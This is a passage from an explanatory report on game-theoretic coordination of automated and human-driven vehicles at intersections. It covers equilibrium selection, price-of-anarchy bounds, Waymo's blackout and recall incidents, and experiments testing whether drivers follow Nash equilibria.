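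where κ is its aggressiveness, from 0 to 1. The safety cost rises as two vehicles' expected arrival times at a conflict point get closer together. The efficiency cost is proportional to the square of the difference between the vehicle's speed and its maximum speed.

The program finds the Nash solution by optimising every vehicle's controls at once. In the Stackelberg solution, the vehicle due to reach the conflict point first becomes the leader. The program plays the game only between vehicles whose predicted collision risk is above a threshold. This roughly halved the computing time, to an average of 11.6 milliseconds per step for Nash and 12.9 for Stackelberg.

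In a five-vehicle test on real control hardware, Hang and colleagues measured the shortest time to collision between pairs of simulated vehicles. From the first setting to the second, V1's aggressiveness rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and V3's fell from 0.85 to 0.2.

| Pair and setting | Nash | Stackelberg |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 crossing, first setting | 2.53 s | 3.93 s |
| V1 and V2 crossing, second setting | 5.74 s | 6.28 s |
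| V1 and V3 merging, first setting | 2.39 s | 2.50 s |
| V3 following V4, first setting | 30.39 s | 30.39 s |
| V3 following V4, second setting | 18.42 s | 19.04 s |

The Stackelberg solution was at least as safe by this measure in every case. Leadership shortened the gap in the timing example, however, so its effect on safety varies. Hang and colleagues' leader probably widened the gap by speeding up, which also improved its own efficiency.

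These tests provide less evidence about who should go first, because the two methods led to similar driving and the vehicles' aggressiveness and starting positions already strongly influenced the order. Hang and colleagues also cite a result that guarantees a single Nash equilibrium, but it applies only when the vehicles affect each other weakly, so it doesn't cover two cars heading for the same crossing point, which affect each other strongly.

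Having a leader did not keep two aggressive vehicles apart either. In a three-vehicle test of the Stackelberg solution, with V1's aggressiveness at 0.8, raising V2's from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the shortest time to collision between the two from 5.43 seconds to 0.80 seconds.

### A signal that both cars can see

A traffic light can select an equilibrium without either car having to lead. Suppose a light shows green to A and red to B half the time, and the reverse otherwise. If A sees green, B has red and will yield, so A loses no time by going and would lose 6 seconds by yielding. If A sees red, B will go, so A loses 4 seconds by yielding and would lose 100 by going. Obeying the light is A's best choice in both cases, and B's too. Each loses 2 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 when they choose at random separately.

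This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. An outside device draws a list of actions at random and tells each player only its own action. If π(s) is the probability of drawing list s, the draw is a correlated equilibrium when, for every vehicle i, every action sᵢ it may be told to take and every alternative tᵢ,

Σ π(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) [Jᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

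where the sum covers all the possible actions s₋ᵢ of the other vehicles. In other words, no vehicle can lower its average cost by disobeying, given what its own signal reveals about the others.

The device need not treat the vehicles equally. If it gives the lorry green with probability q, the average social cost is 4q + 10(1 − q), and both drivers still have reason to obey for any q. Always giving the lorry green achieves the social optimum, but someone has to choose q, and the car's driver would prefer a different value.

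A red light is self-enforcing only if the driver thinks another vehicle may be coming through on green. Suppose the light sometimes shows red to both cars. A driver facing red then gains by disobeying if the chance that the other car has green is below 1/17, which happens when both lights are red more than eight-ninths of the time. A driver who can see that the cross street is empty has even less reason to wait. In that case, the equilibrium gives the driver no reason to stop, so the law or the driver's own principles must enforce the red light.

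Other shared signals could also decide who goes first at an intersection without lights. Two connected cars could use a random number that both receive, or a roadside computer could assign them passing times. At a four-way stop, the order of arrival is the signal, but drivers who arrive almost together may each think they were first.

A signal fails if the cars interpret it differently. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives the example of two cars approaching a yellow light. If both predict that it will stay yellow long enough to pass, both should keep moving. But a car may wrongly assume that the other has made the same prediction and plan around an action that the other won't take. The paper also describes a game with two Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria, and leaves a systematic way of choosing between them to future work.

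### Working it out from the other car's movement

Without a rule or signal, a car can infer from the other car's movement which equilibrium its driver has in mind. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to intend to go first or second. B then speeds up, which is four times as likely if B intends to go first. This raises the probability that B intends to go first to 80%. If B speeds up again and this evidence is just as strong, the probability rises to 94%, and A should yield.

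*Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a planning method for a robot moving among people. The method runs an equilibrium solver from many random guesses to find a set of possible equilibria. It compares the movements each equilibrium predicts with those the robot observes, and gives more weight to the equilibria that fit. The robot then plays its own part in the most likely equilibrium, and the process repeats as new observations arrive.

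With two players on crossing paths, the solver found two kinds of equilibrium, one for each order of passage, and the player who went first had a slightly lower cost. With three players, it found eight. Six were the possible orders of passage, and in the other two the players circled each other, clockwise or anticlockwise, at almost constant speed. These two had the lowest costs for everyone, so a controller that considers only who goes first can miss better options where there is room to steer.

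Over 100 simulations with three players, the method predicted movements more accurately than a method that picked an equilibrium at random. When the robot used the predictions to choose its own actions, all three players had lower costs than when it stuck to a randomly chosen equilibrium. But the simulated people followed equilibria from the same kind of solver, and the robot knew their costs. Real drivers' costs are unknown, and their movements may not fit any equilibrium on the robot's list.

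Speed is another limitation. With three players, the program could update each equilibrium in just under 2 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time planning once it had started. With five, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 30 metres from a crossing, has about 2 seconds to watch other traffic before it must brake to stop in time, if it slows at 5 metres per second squared. Peters and colleagues ran the program on a single processor thread and expected it to be faster on several.

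The method also assumes that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium and that the robot should adapt to it. This avoids a problem that could arise if both cars used the method. Each might see the other slowing down and decide to go, then see the other speeding up and decide to yield. A car that adapts is also easy to exploit, because a driver who knows this can accelerate early and always go first.

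### Driverless taxis at dark traffic lights

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. *Waymo's Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops, so a priority rule replaces the missing signal. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday. But the software sometimes requests a confirmation check before proceeding, and so many requests came at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited for a response and added to the congestion.

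Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes taxis stopping where they were or pulling over with their hazard lights on, and cites a local newspaper's report that they blocked intersections. Waymo suspended the service until Sunday evening. By the company's account, then, the cars had a rule for who went first, and the trouble came from delays in following it. Such a rule works only if each car moves when its turn comes. If a car doesn't move, the drivers behind it are stuck, and those on the other roads have to guess whether to go.

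Driverless cars are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure, according to another Fortune article (2025). In it, the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman calls the scale of the disruption concerning. In the two-car table, stopping is the cautious choice because it limits the loss to 6 seconds. But in the table, the car stops before the crossing, where it isn't in anyone's way. Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars information about regional outages, so they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

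When the lights fail, a police officer may direct traffic, which gives drivers an outside signal again. If a car sets off while the officer is waving cross traffic through, a safe order of passage can become the outcome in which both cars go. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A second recall, which Sinkewicz (2026) also covers in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, concerned closed freeway lanes.

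In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan sees the hand-signal problem as part of a wider one, that driving is social as well as rule-based. When traffic lights fail, drivers nod or wave to show whose turn it is. A driver can select an equilibrium in a second by waving, but only if the other car's driver or software recognises the wave and trusts the person who made it.

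## How much efficiency is lost when each vehicle minimises its own cost?

Vehicles that agree on an equilibrium may still agree on a wasteful one, and in some games every equilibrium wastes something. Game theorists measure the waste by dividing the social cost of an equilibrium by that of the social optimum. They use two versions of this ratio:

**price of anarchy** = social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium ÷ social cost of the social optimum

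**price of stability** = social cost of the best Nash equilibrium ÷ social cost of the social optimum

Neither the price of anarchy nor the price of stability can be less than 1. In the crossing game with the car and the lorry, the total delay is 10 seconds if the car goes first and 4 if the lorry does, and both orders are equilibria. The price of anarchy is therefore 10/4, or 2.5, and the price of stability is 4/4, or 1. A priority rule that always sent the lorry first would remove the loss.

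Other small games give different results:

| Game | Social optimum | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two equal cars crossing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| car and lorry crossing | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 2.5 |
| two cars adjusting their arrival times | 1.60 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| blocking a junction | 20 | 26 | 26 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

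The last two games each have only one equilibrium, so no rule about who goes first can help. A better outcome requires changing the drivers' costs or options, for example by fining drivers who block the junction.

The table leaves out random strategies. If the car and the lorry each choose at random whether to go, using their equilibrium probabilities, they lose a combined 17.6 seconds on average. Including this case would raise the price of anarchy to 4.4.

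Both ratios also depend on what the costs include. Suppose the car and the lorry each need 10 seconds to cross on an empty road, and the cost includes that time as well as the delay. The totals become 30 and 24 seconds, and the price of anarchy falls from 2.5 to 1.25, although the wrong order still wastes 6 seconds. Two studies can therefore report different ratios for identical driving.

A low price of anarchy weakens the case for central control. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), which is about route choice, notes that it may be justifiable not to intervene in a network where drivers' self-interest doesn't raise the total cost. A perfect coordinator could cut the total cost by at most 60% when the price of anarchy is 2.5, and by at most 20% when it is 1.25.

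### Driving as competition for road space

Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, derived the first general limits on the price of anarchy for driving. They treat driving as a congestion game, in which players choose among shared resources and each resource costs its users more as more players choose it. Each resource is a small patch of road at one moment, whereas in models of route choice the resources are roads.

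The model divides the road into a grid, with half-metre squares in one example, and time into steps. A trajectory is a list of the squares a vehicle occupies at each step. The model treats the same square at different times as separate resources, so two vehicles can use it a few seconds apart without competing.

This grid would register collisions but not near misses. Zanardi and colleagues therefore add copies of it in which each vehicle occupies a larger area, with radii of 1.5, 3.5 and 6 metres in their example. Two cars 5 metres apart overlap only at the two larger radii, so they incur some cost for being close. Giving more weight to the smaller areas makes the cost rise more steeply as the cars approach each other.

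Each vehicle's cost is the sum of two parts. Its proximity cost depends on how many vehicles share its patches of road. Its personal cost, which includes things like travel time and hard acceleration, depends only on its own trajectory. Vehicles affect each other only through proximity costs, so less efficiency should be lost when personal costs make up more of the total.

The limit captures this with a number α. In every equilibrium and every social optimum, each vehicle's personal cost must be at least α times its proximity cost. If the cost of a patch rises linearly with the number of vehicles using it,

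price of anarchy ≤ (5 + 3α) / (2 + 3α).

The limit is 2.5 when personal costs do not count (α = 0), 8/5 (1.6) when they are at least equal to proximity costs, and 11/8 (1.375) when they are at least twice as large. It approaches 1 as α grows.

A more general formula covers costs that rise faster than the number of vehicles. The table compares linear costs with quadratic costs, which can rise with the square of the number of vehicles.

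| Personal costs compared with proximity costs | Limit, linear | Limit, quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| negligible (α = 0) | 2.5 | 9.58 |
| at least equal (α = 1) | 1.6 | 3.33 |
| at least twice as large (α = 2) | 1.375 | 2.31 |

Zanardi and colleagues expect mild growth in practice, and note that most driving models already assume that each extra neighbour adds the same amount.

### Where the limit comes from

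The proof compares an equilibrium with the social optimum one vehicle at a time. Let P and Q be the vehicles' total proximity and personal costs at the equilibrium, and P* and Q* the same totals at the optimum. If a single vehicle switched to the trajectory it would follow at the optimum, it would not gain, because the others are still at the equilibrium. Adding up these comparisons for all the vehicles gives

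P + Q ≤ D + Q*,

where D is the total proximity cost that the vehicles would face if each switched alone.

Consider a patch that x vehicles use at the equilibrium and y vehicles use at the optimum, and suppose each user pays an amount equal to the number of users. A vehicle that switched to this patch would find at most x + 1 users there, including itself. The y vehicles would therefore pay at most y(x + 1) in all. For whole numbers,

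y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x².

The patch's total cost is y² at the optimum and x² at the equilibrium, so adding up all the patches gives

P + Q ≤ (5/3)P* + (1/3)P + Q*.

Without personal costs, this becomes (2/3)P ≤ (5/3)P*, so P is at most 2.5 times P*. Personal costs appear on both sides without a multiplier, which brings the ratio closer to 1. The conditions Q ≥ αP and Q* ≥ αP* then give the formula with α.

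It is a coincidence that the car and the lorry also had a price of anarchy of 2.5. With linear costs, a vehicle's cost for sharing a patch with one other vehicle is at most twice its cost for using the patch alone, so a collision can have a very high cost only if driving alone has a high cost too. For a collision to add 100 seconds to each vehicle's cost, the model must also assign each vehicle 100 seconds for using the crossing alone. The totals for the two orders then become 210 and 204, a ratio of only 1.03.

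The limit of 2.5 therefore doesn't apply to delay alone. If yielding delayed the lorry by 40 seconds instead of 10, the wrong order would cause ten times as much delay as the right one, but the ratio in the congestion model would be 240/204, or 1.18. Steeper cost functions can penalise collisions heavily without assigning such a high cost to empty road, but they also raise the limit.

The corresponding limit for route choice is lower, at 4/3 for linear costs according to *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*. The worst case is the network of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows everyone down. This limit assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, whereas at a crossing a single vehicle can make another one stop.

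### What learning vehicles lost

Zanardi and colleagues also measured the efficiency loss in simulations of an intersection and a merge, with two to four vehicles. Each vehicle could keep its lane, slow down or change lanes. The simulations penalised each vehicle for being close to others, taking time and accelerating hard, with large penalties for crashing or leaving the road.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to find equilibria, training a separate policy for each vehicle on that vehicle's costs alone. They trained a single policy to control all the vehicles to find the social optimum. They repeated the training several times and divided the cost of the worst equilibrium they found by the lowest social cost they found. They averaged the costs over 200 runs of each policy because the policies involve some randomness.

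| Vehicles | Intersection: stable policies found | Intersection: ratio | Merge: stable policies found | Merge: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.28 | 10 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.22 | 10 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.18 | 7 | 1.27 |

Different training runs produced different crossing orders, which Zanardi and colleagues call "driving cultures". With four vehicles at the intersection, some orders came close to the lowest social cost and others were clearly worse. The runs differed only by chance, so vehicles trained separately could easily learn a wasteful order.

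The ratios underestimate the price of anarchy, because finding the worst equilibrium would require finding all of them, and five to ten training runs can easily miss it. The central policy may also have fallen short of the social optimum, which would make the equilibria look better than they are. The researchers also found fewer policies in the larger games, so the falling ratios at the intersection don't show that self-interest does less harm with more vehicles.

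If training stopped before the vehicles reached an equilibrium, the estimated efficiency loss could be too high, because a bad result might be worse than any real equilibrium. Zanardi and colleagues treat the policies as equilibria based on theoretical results about learning in similar games.

They conclude that central control improves results only marginally and requires much more computation. A ratio of 1.28 is not obviously marginal, though, since the cost of the worst equilibrium was 28% higher than that of the best result.

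### A function that picks an equilibrium

If a designer can choose which equilibrium the vehicles play, the chosen equilibrium matters more than the worst one. Hu, Wang, Zhang and Di bound the cost of the chosen equilibrium in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, which also contains the simulation of major-road and minor-road traffic. They choose it with a potential function, as the controller of Kataria and colleagues did. When one vehicle alone changes its strategy, the function changes by the same amount as that vehicle's cost. Where the function is lowest, no vehicle can reduce its own cost by acting alone, so that point is a Nash equilibrium.

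The car and the lorry have such a function. If we set it to 0 when both yield, it is −6 when the car goes first, because the car saves 6 seconds, and −12 when the lorry goes first, because the lorry saves 12. It rises to 84 if the second vehicle goes too, whichever went first. The function is lowest when the lorry goes first, so minimising it selects that order, which is also the social optimum.

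A potential function doesn't always select the social optimum, because it counts interactions differently from the social cost. Hu and colleagues divide each vehicle's cost into a personal part, Qᵢ, and a part for its closeness to each other vehicle. If the interactions are symmetric, closeness between vehicles i and j costs each of them the same amount, Kᵢⱼ. The potential function Φ and the social cost C are then

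Φ = Σ Qᵢ + Σ Kᵢⱼ

C = Σ Qᵢ + 2 Σ Kᵢⱼ,

where the sums of Kᵢⱼ include each pair of vehicles once. The social cost counts each interaction twice because both vehicles suffer from it. The potential function counts it once because a vehicle that acts alone considers only its own share.

In the timing example, where two cars shift their arrivals by a and b seconds to open a 2-second gap, the potential function is

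a² + b² + (2 − a − b)².

The function is lowest when each car shifts by 0.67 seconds, which is the equilibrium. Doubling its last term gives the social cost, which is lowest when each car shifts by 0.8 seconds.

If no cost is negative, Φ is never more than C, and C is never more than 2Φ. Let s be the list of strategies with the lowest potential and o the social optimum. Then

C(s) ≤ 2Φ(s) ≤ 2Φ(o) ≤ 2C(o).

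The middle step holds because s minimises the potential. The selected equilibrium therefore has at most twice the cost of the social optimum, so the price of stability is at most 2. Other equilibria may have higher costs.

The loss can come very close to this limit. Suppose one vehicle can avoid passing close to another by taking a detour that costs it 1, while passing close costs each vehicle 0.99. The first vehicle saves 0.01 by not taking the detour, so the total cost is 1.98 instead of 1.

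*Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) also models an unsignalised intersection with a potential function and trains its driving policy on recorded traffic.

### When one vehicle minds closeness more than the other

The driver of a small car may mind a near miss with a lorry more than the lorry's driver does. Hu and colleagues give each vehicle a weight for its closeness to each other vehicle. If two vehicles' weights on each other differ, the simple potential function is only approximate. When one vehicle changes its strategy, the change in the function can differ from the change in that vehicle's cost by up to ε. The strategies that minimise the function are then an approximate equilibrium, in which no vehicle can lower its cost by more than ε by changing only its own strategy. The limit on ε rises with the length of the encounter,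 the size of the closeness penalty and the difference between the weights.

Rescaling the costs can reduce the error. Multiplying all of one vehicle's costs by 3 doesn't change its choices, just as measuring a delay in minutes instead of seconds doesn't change which delay is shorter. Hu and colleagues choose a multiplier for each vehicle so that the two sides of each interaction match as closely as possible.

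An exact match is always possible for two vehicles if each is penalised for being close to the other. With more vehicles, the weights must also be consistent around every loop. For vehicles 1, 2 and 3, the product of the weights of 1 on 2, 2 on 3 and 3 on 1 must equal the product of the weights of 2 on 1, 3 on 2 and 1 on 3.

Hu and colleagues tested rescaling on nine vehicles of three sizes, with weights that nearly satisfied this condition. Without rescaling, one vehicle could have cut its own cost by 65% if it alone had changed strategy, whereas with rescaling no vehicle could have cut its cost by more than 4% this way.

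Unequal weights also weaken the guarantee about efficiency. Suppose vehicle 1 gives closeness a weight of 3 and vehicle 2 gives it a weight of 1. Their costs are Q₁ + 3K and Q₂ + K. Multiplying vehicle 2's costs by 3 makes the interactions match, and the functions become

Φ = Q₁ + 3Q₂ + 3K

C = Q₁ + Q₂ + 4K.

Comparing the terms shows that Φ is between 3/4 of C and 3 times C. The cost of the selected equilibrium is therefore at most 3 ÷ 3/4 = 4 times the social optimum, compared with twice for equal weights.

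Suppose, as in the detour example, that vehicle 2 can avoid the close pass at a cost of 1, and that K is 0.99. Vehicle 2 saves 0.01 by staying on its path but adds 2.97 to vehicle 1's cost, so the total cost is 3.96 instead of 1. The loss would be much smaller if vehicle 1 could make the detour instead. It would take any detour that cost less than 3K, so it would refuse one that would lower the total cost only if the detour cost between 3K and 4K. The total would then be at most a third higher than necessary.

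In their simulation of an intersection with a major road, Hu and colleagues represented priority by giving major-road vehicles 30 times as much weight on keeping their target speed. This is a personal cost, and the closeness weights were equal, so the limit of 2 applies to the equilibrium with the lowest potential, provided that training found it. The simulations show how vehicles behave and whether they are close to equilibrium, but not how the total cost compares with the social optimum.

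### Direct comparisons

In the four-vehicle test by Hang and colleagues, overall speed was 8% higher when the controller minimised the vehicles' summed cost than when each vehicle minimised its own. The aggressive car, V1, had a smoother ride, while the other three accelerated and braked harder. V1's shortest distance to V4 nearly doubled, from 4.21 to 8.16 metres, but its shortest distances to V2 and V3 fell by almost a metre each. The 8% can't serve as a price of anarchy because it measures only speed, and comfort and spacing also changed.

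*Cooperative Decision Making of Connected Automated Vehicles at Multi-lane Merging Zone* (2021) compares costs for three vehicles at a merge. Every vehicle had a lower cost when the three minimised the sum of their costs than when each minimised only its own, so the self-interested outcome was not Pareto-optimal.

*Non-Cooperative and Cooperative Driving Strategies at Unsignalized Intersections* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents two versions of a controller, both of which use imperfect data about nearby vehicles to allow for communication disturbances. In the non-cooperative version, each vehicle minimises its own cost, and the vehicles' strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. In the cooperative version, the vehicles coordinate to minimise a joint cost, and their strategies converge to what Huang and colleagues call a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. The name fits because all the vehicles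 share one cost, as they do under Rakha and colleagues' coordinator.

In simulation, vehicles crossed faster under this approach than under traditional games with a short list of actions, and they avoided collisions despite the disturbances. That advantage comes from the method of control, so it doesn't measure how much time vehicles lose by not cooperating.

#### Efficient self-interest on a ring road

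Self-interested vehicles can sometimes improve traffic without any joint plan. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, simulated automated and human-driven cars on a three-lane, 1-kilometre ring road. The automated cars learned when to change lanes, using a reward equal to their own speed minus a penalty for each lane change.

The automated cars gradually formed groups and moved into lanes of their own. This saved space because in the simulation they followed each other at 1 second but stayed 1.25 seconds behind human-driven cars. The maximum flow was 90 to 130 vehicles per hour per lane higher than in a simulation that used a standard lane-changing model. Chen and colleagues estimate that human-driven cars received about 65% of the benefit, measured as spare road space.

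The paper describes its results as Pareto-efficient equilibria, but its test is weaker than the usual definition. It compares the average speeds of the two groups of cars with those under the standard model. In all 12 combinations of traffic density and share of automated cars, neither group was more than 4% slower. That result doesn't rule out another arrangement in which everyone would be faster. The cars also weren't purely self-interested, since the penalty for lane changes partly reflected the disruption to other traffic.

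The study was of a ring road, not an intersection. Drivers on the ring road gained by sorting themselves into lanes, which also helped other drivers. At an intersection, two cars on crossing paths can't both go first, however they arrange themselves beforehand.

### Vehicles that react to each other

Zanardi and colleagues' limits apply to open-loop strategies, in which each vehicle commits to its whole trajectory at the start. Real drivers and the learning vehicles in the experiments use feedback strategies, adjusting to what they see, so the limits don't strictly cover them.

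Players can lose more efficiency with feedback strategies than with open-loop strategies. *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* (Başar and Zhu, 2011) analyses games in which all players try to bring a shared quantity, x, back to zero. In a simple version, each player's cost accumulates at a rate of x² plus the square of its effort, and x changes at a rate equal to the sum of the efforts. For n identical players, the paper's equations give a price of anarchy of (n + 1)/(2√n) with open-loop strategies and n/√(2n − 1) with feedback strategies.

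| Players | Open-loop | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 2.29 |

With feedback, a player that makes less effort leaves x larger, and the others respond by making more. This gives every player an extra reason to make less effort. Two cars that need to open a gap could have a similar incentive, since a car that brakes late may cause the other to brake harder.

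Başar and Zhu state that feedback strategies do better than open-loop strategies with two players but worse with three or more. They base this on an approximation for large groups, but in the table's exact figures open-loop strategies already do better with two players. When players differ, feedback strategies can give the lower cost. In large groups, the cost under open-loop strategies is between 0.71 and 1.41 times the cost under feedback strategies.

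These games are much simpler than driving, and Başar and Zhu apply them to data flows in communication networks. But the loss in this example keeps growing with the number of players, so a limit on the loss in open-loop driving may not hold for drivers who react.

Hu and colleagues' limit has a similar gap. Each of their vehicles can respond only to its own position and speed, so the limit doesn't cover a car that waits to see whether the other one slows down.

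### Misjudged intentions

Both ratios assume that the vehicles reach an equilibrium. If the car and the lorry misjudge each other and both go, the social cost is 200 seconds, or 50 times the optimum. If both yield, it is 18 seconds, or 4.5 times the optimum, which is still higher than for either crossing order.

Even rare collisions can waste more time on average than choosing the wrong order. Sending the car first wastes 6 seconds every time compared with the optimum. A collision wastes 196 seconds, so a 3% chance of one wastes about as much time on average. If a collision counts as a loss of 10,000 seconds for each vehicle, a 0.03% chance is enough. Designers should therefore usually prefer an order that everyone understands to a slightly faster one that some drivers might misread.

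A vehicle can also misestimate how much delay or closeness counts in other vehicles' costs. In the method of Hu and colleagues, the wrong weights would produce the wrong potential function, whose minimum might not be an equilibrium of the real game. Hu and colleagues leave the effect of such errors on efficiency to future work.

### Who bears the loss

The price of anarchy is a ratio of total costs, so it doesn't show how the cost is divided between vehicles. In the crossing game with two equal cars, it is 1 whichever car goes first, even if the same car waits every time.

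Başar and Zhu define the price of cooperation for each player as the player's cost when the players take each other's costs into account, divided by the player's cost in the equilibrium that is worst for that player. If the two cars in the timing example cooperate fully, the ratio is 0.9 for each, so both gain. In the junction-blocking game, it is 10/13, or about 0.77, for each driver.

The ratio is 0 for the lorry, which no longer waits, and 1 for the car, because the ratio compares cooperating with the car's worst equilibrium, in which it also waits. Cooperating leaves the car no worse off than in that equilibrium, but delays it by 4 seconds if the drivers would otherwise have let it go first.

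## Do human drivers behave as a Nash equilibrium predicts?

Song and Lin choose Nash control because they consider it more realistic than Pareto-optimal control. Their argument relies on drivers being self-interested, but drivers need more than self-interest to reason their way to a Nash equilibrium. Each driver must:

1. know the other drivers' costs well enough to predict what they will do
2. work out which action keeps their own cost lowest, given those predictions
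3. expect the others to reason in the same way.

These assumptions demand a lot of a driver who has a second or two to judge how much a stranger minds waiting. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, argue that drivers turning left across oncoming traffic are not the perfect optimisers that Nash models assume. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, find the third assumption especially problematic because an automated car and a human driver would have to agree on what kind of reasoning they are both using.

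Drivers can also reach an equilibrium without any of this reasoning, simply by following a priority rule.

### What a test can show

Researchers can't observe a driver's preferences directly. If a driver who could have gone first waits and loses 4 seconds, this may be a mistake, or the driver may enjoy being polite or fear a crash more than the researchers assumed. Every test of equilibrium behaviour therefore also tests the cost function the researchers chose. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, acknowledge that behaviour is off-equilibrium only relative to a set of assumed preferences.

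Multiple equilibria also make the theory hard to test. In the two-car game, either car going first is an equilibrium, so only a collision or a mutual wait would contradict the theory. To get a sharper prediction, researchers must either add a rule that selects one equilibrium or use the mixed equilibrium, which gives a probability for each action.

### Drivers and pedestrians in linked simulators

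Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested the mixed equilibrium at the University of Leeds in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*. They connected a driving simulator to a room where a pedestrian could walk across a projected street. Each of 32 driver-pedestrian pairs met 40 times, half the time at a zebra crossing and half at an unmarked one. The pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus stop to the kerb when the car was 3 to 7 seconds away. The researchers told both people to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe.

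At the zebra crossing, the pedestrian always went first except at the two shortest time gaps, and nine of the 32 pedestrians went first every time. At the unmarked crossing, few pedestrians went first at the shortest gap and more did as the gap grew, but three never went first.

As a baseline, Kalantari and colleagues solved an existing game model for its mixed Nash equilibrium. The payoffs in that model combine the risk of a conflict with the time each person loses. Their own model uses different payoffs, including a larger penalty for going without priority. It also replaces the equilibrium with a gradual process in which each person repeatedly updates the value of going or waiting, based on how likely the other seems to go. Its prediction error was 70% lower than the baseline's at the zebra crossing and 67% lower at the unmarked one. They conclude that we can't expect road users to follow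 the Nash equilibrium.

The new model changed both the payoffs and the solution method, so the 70% and 67% don't measure the failure of the equilibrium alone. But when both methods used the new payoffs, the gradual process still predicted much better than the mixed equilibrium, especially at the unmarked crossing. This isn't surprising, since each player's probability in a mixed equilibrium depends on the other player's payoffs, as in the earlier example of the car and the lorry.

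The study didn't test the pure equilibrium that a priority rule would select. At a zebra crossing, the pedestrian goes and the driver yields in that equilibrium, and this happened at all but the two shortest gaps. The results are therefore strong evidence that people don't randomise as the mixed equilibrium predicts, but only weak evidence that they don't settle on a pure equilibrium.

The second-best model did not use game theory. It predicts the pedestrian's choice from the type of crossing, the car's time to arrival and how long the pedestrian has waited. Much of the behaviour was therefore predictable without assuming that the driver or the pedestrian reasoned about the other.

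*Is Equilibrium in Transport Pure Nash, Mixed or Stochastic?* reports that pure equilibria explain people's transport choices in laboratory experiments poorly, while mixed equilibria fit the overall totals better but not the variation in choices.

### Drivers who make mistakes

One alternative to the Nash equilibrium assumes that drivers usually choose the best action but sometimes make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer. In this model, called quantal response, the probability of choosing action a is

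P(a) = e^(−λC(a)) / Σ e^(−λC(a′)),

where C(a) is the driver's expected cost for that action, the sum covers all the available actions a′, and λ measures the driver's precision. If λ is 0, the driver chooses at random. As λ grows, the driver comes closer to always choosing the best action. When every driver responds in this way to the others' actual probabilities, the result is a *quantal response equilibrium*, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995.

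Suppose λ is 0.5 per second in the two-car game, and A expects B to yield. A loses no time by going and 6 seconds by yielding, so A yields needlessly in about one of every 21 encounters. B almost never goes, because going would be about 90 seconds worse for B than yielding.

This model describes a driver who slightly misjudges a gap, but not one who never sees the other car, because inattention doesn't become rarer when a crash would be serious. Sarkar and colleagues object that λ can become a catch-all for different causes, such as indifference between options, conflicting aims or a flaw in the model.

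In the best model in the Leeds study, the new value of an action at each step is γ times its old value plus (1 − γ) times its current expected payoff. The model converts these values into probabilities with the quantal response formula. When the values stop changing, each one equals the expected payoff, so the process ends at a quantal response equilibrium. The Leeds evidence therefore favours a noisy equilibrium over an exact mixed one, but it does not show that road users are in no equilibrium at all.

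*Development of a multi-agent based simulation model for cyclist-pedestrian interactions* (Mah'd Alsaleh, 2021) compared exact and noisy equilibria using recorded movements in three shared spaces in Vancouver and New York. Kalantari and colleagues report that the noisy equilibrium predicted the movements more accurately in a related paper by Alsaleh and Sayed.

#### Left turns in Florida

Lian and colleagues applied quantal response to cars turning left across oncoming traffic. They used 819 frames of drone footage from two Florida intersections with traffic lights where drivers could still turn left through gaps. A neural network estimated how much drivers valued safety, efficiency and right of way, and how their precision changed with distance from the conflict point. On footage not used for training, the model correctly predicted the acceleration choices of about 79% of both turning and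 oncoming drivers.

Lian and colleagues give no corresponding figure for a Nash model, so the 79% doesn't show that the noisy model predicts better. They compared the two models in simulation instead. In one case, both cars started at 10.8 kilometres per hour, about 23 metres from the conflict point. The oncoming car had right of way, but under the Nash model it braked and the turning car went first, while under the noisy model the oncoming car went first.

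In 1,000 runs with random starting positions and speeds, vehicles took an average of 9.1 seconds to finish under the noisy model and 10.2 under the Nash model. There were 19 collisions with the noisy model and 23 with the Nash model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Crossing faster doesn't necessarily mean driving more like a human. Both models also used the same game settings. If these included the values learned for noisy drivers, the Nash model was at a disadvantage.

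### Drivers who think only a few steps ahead

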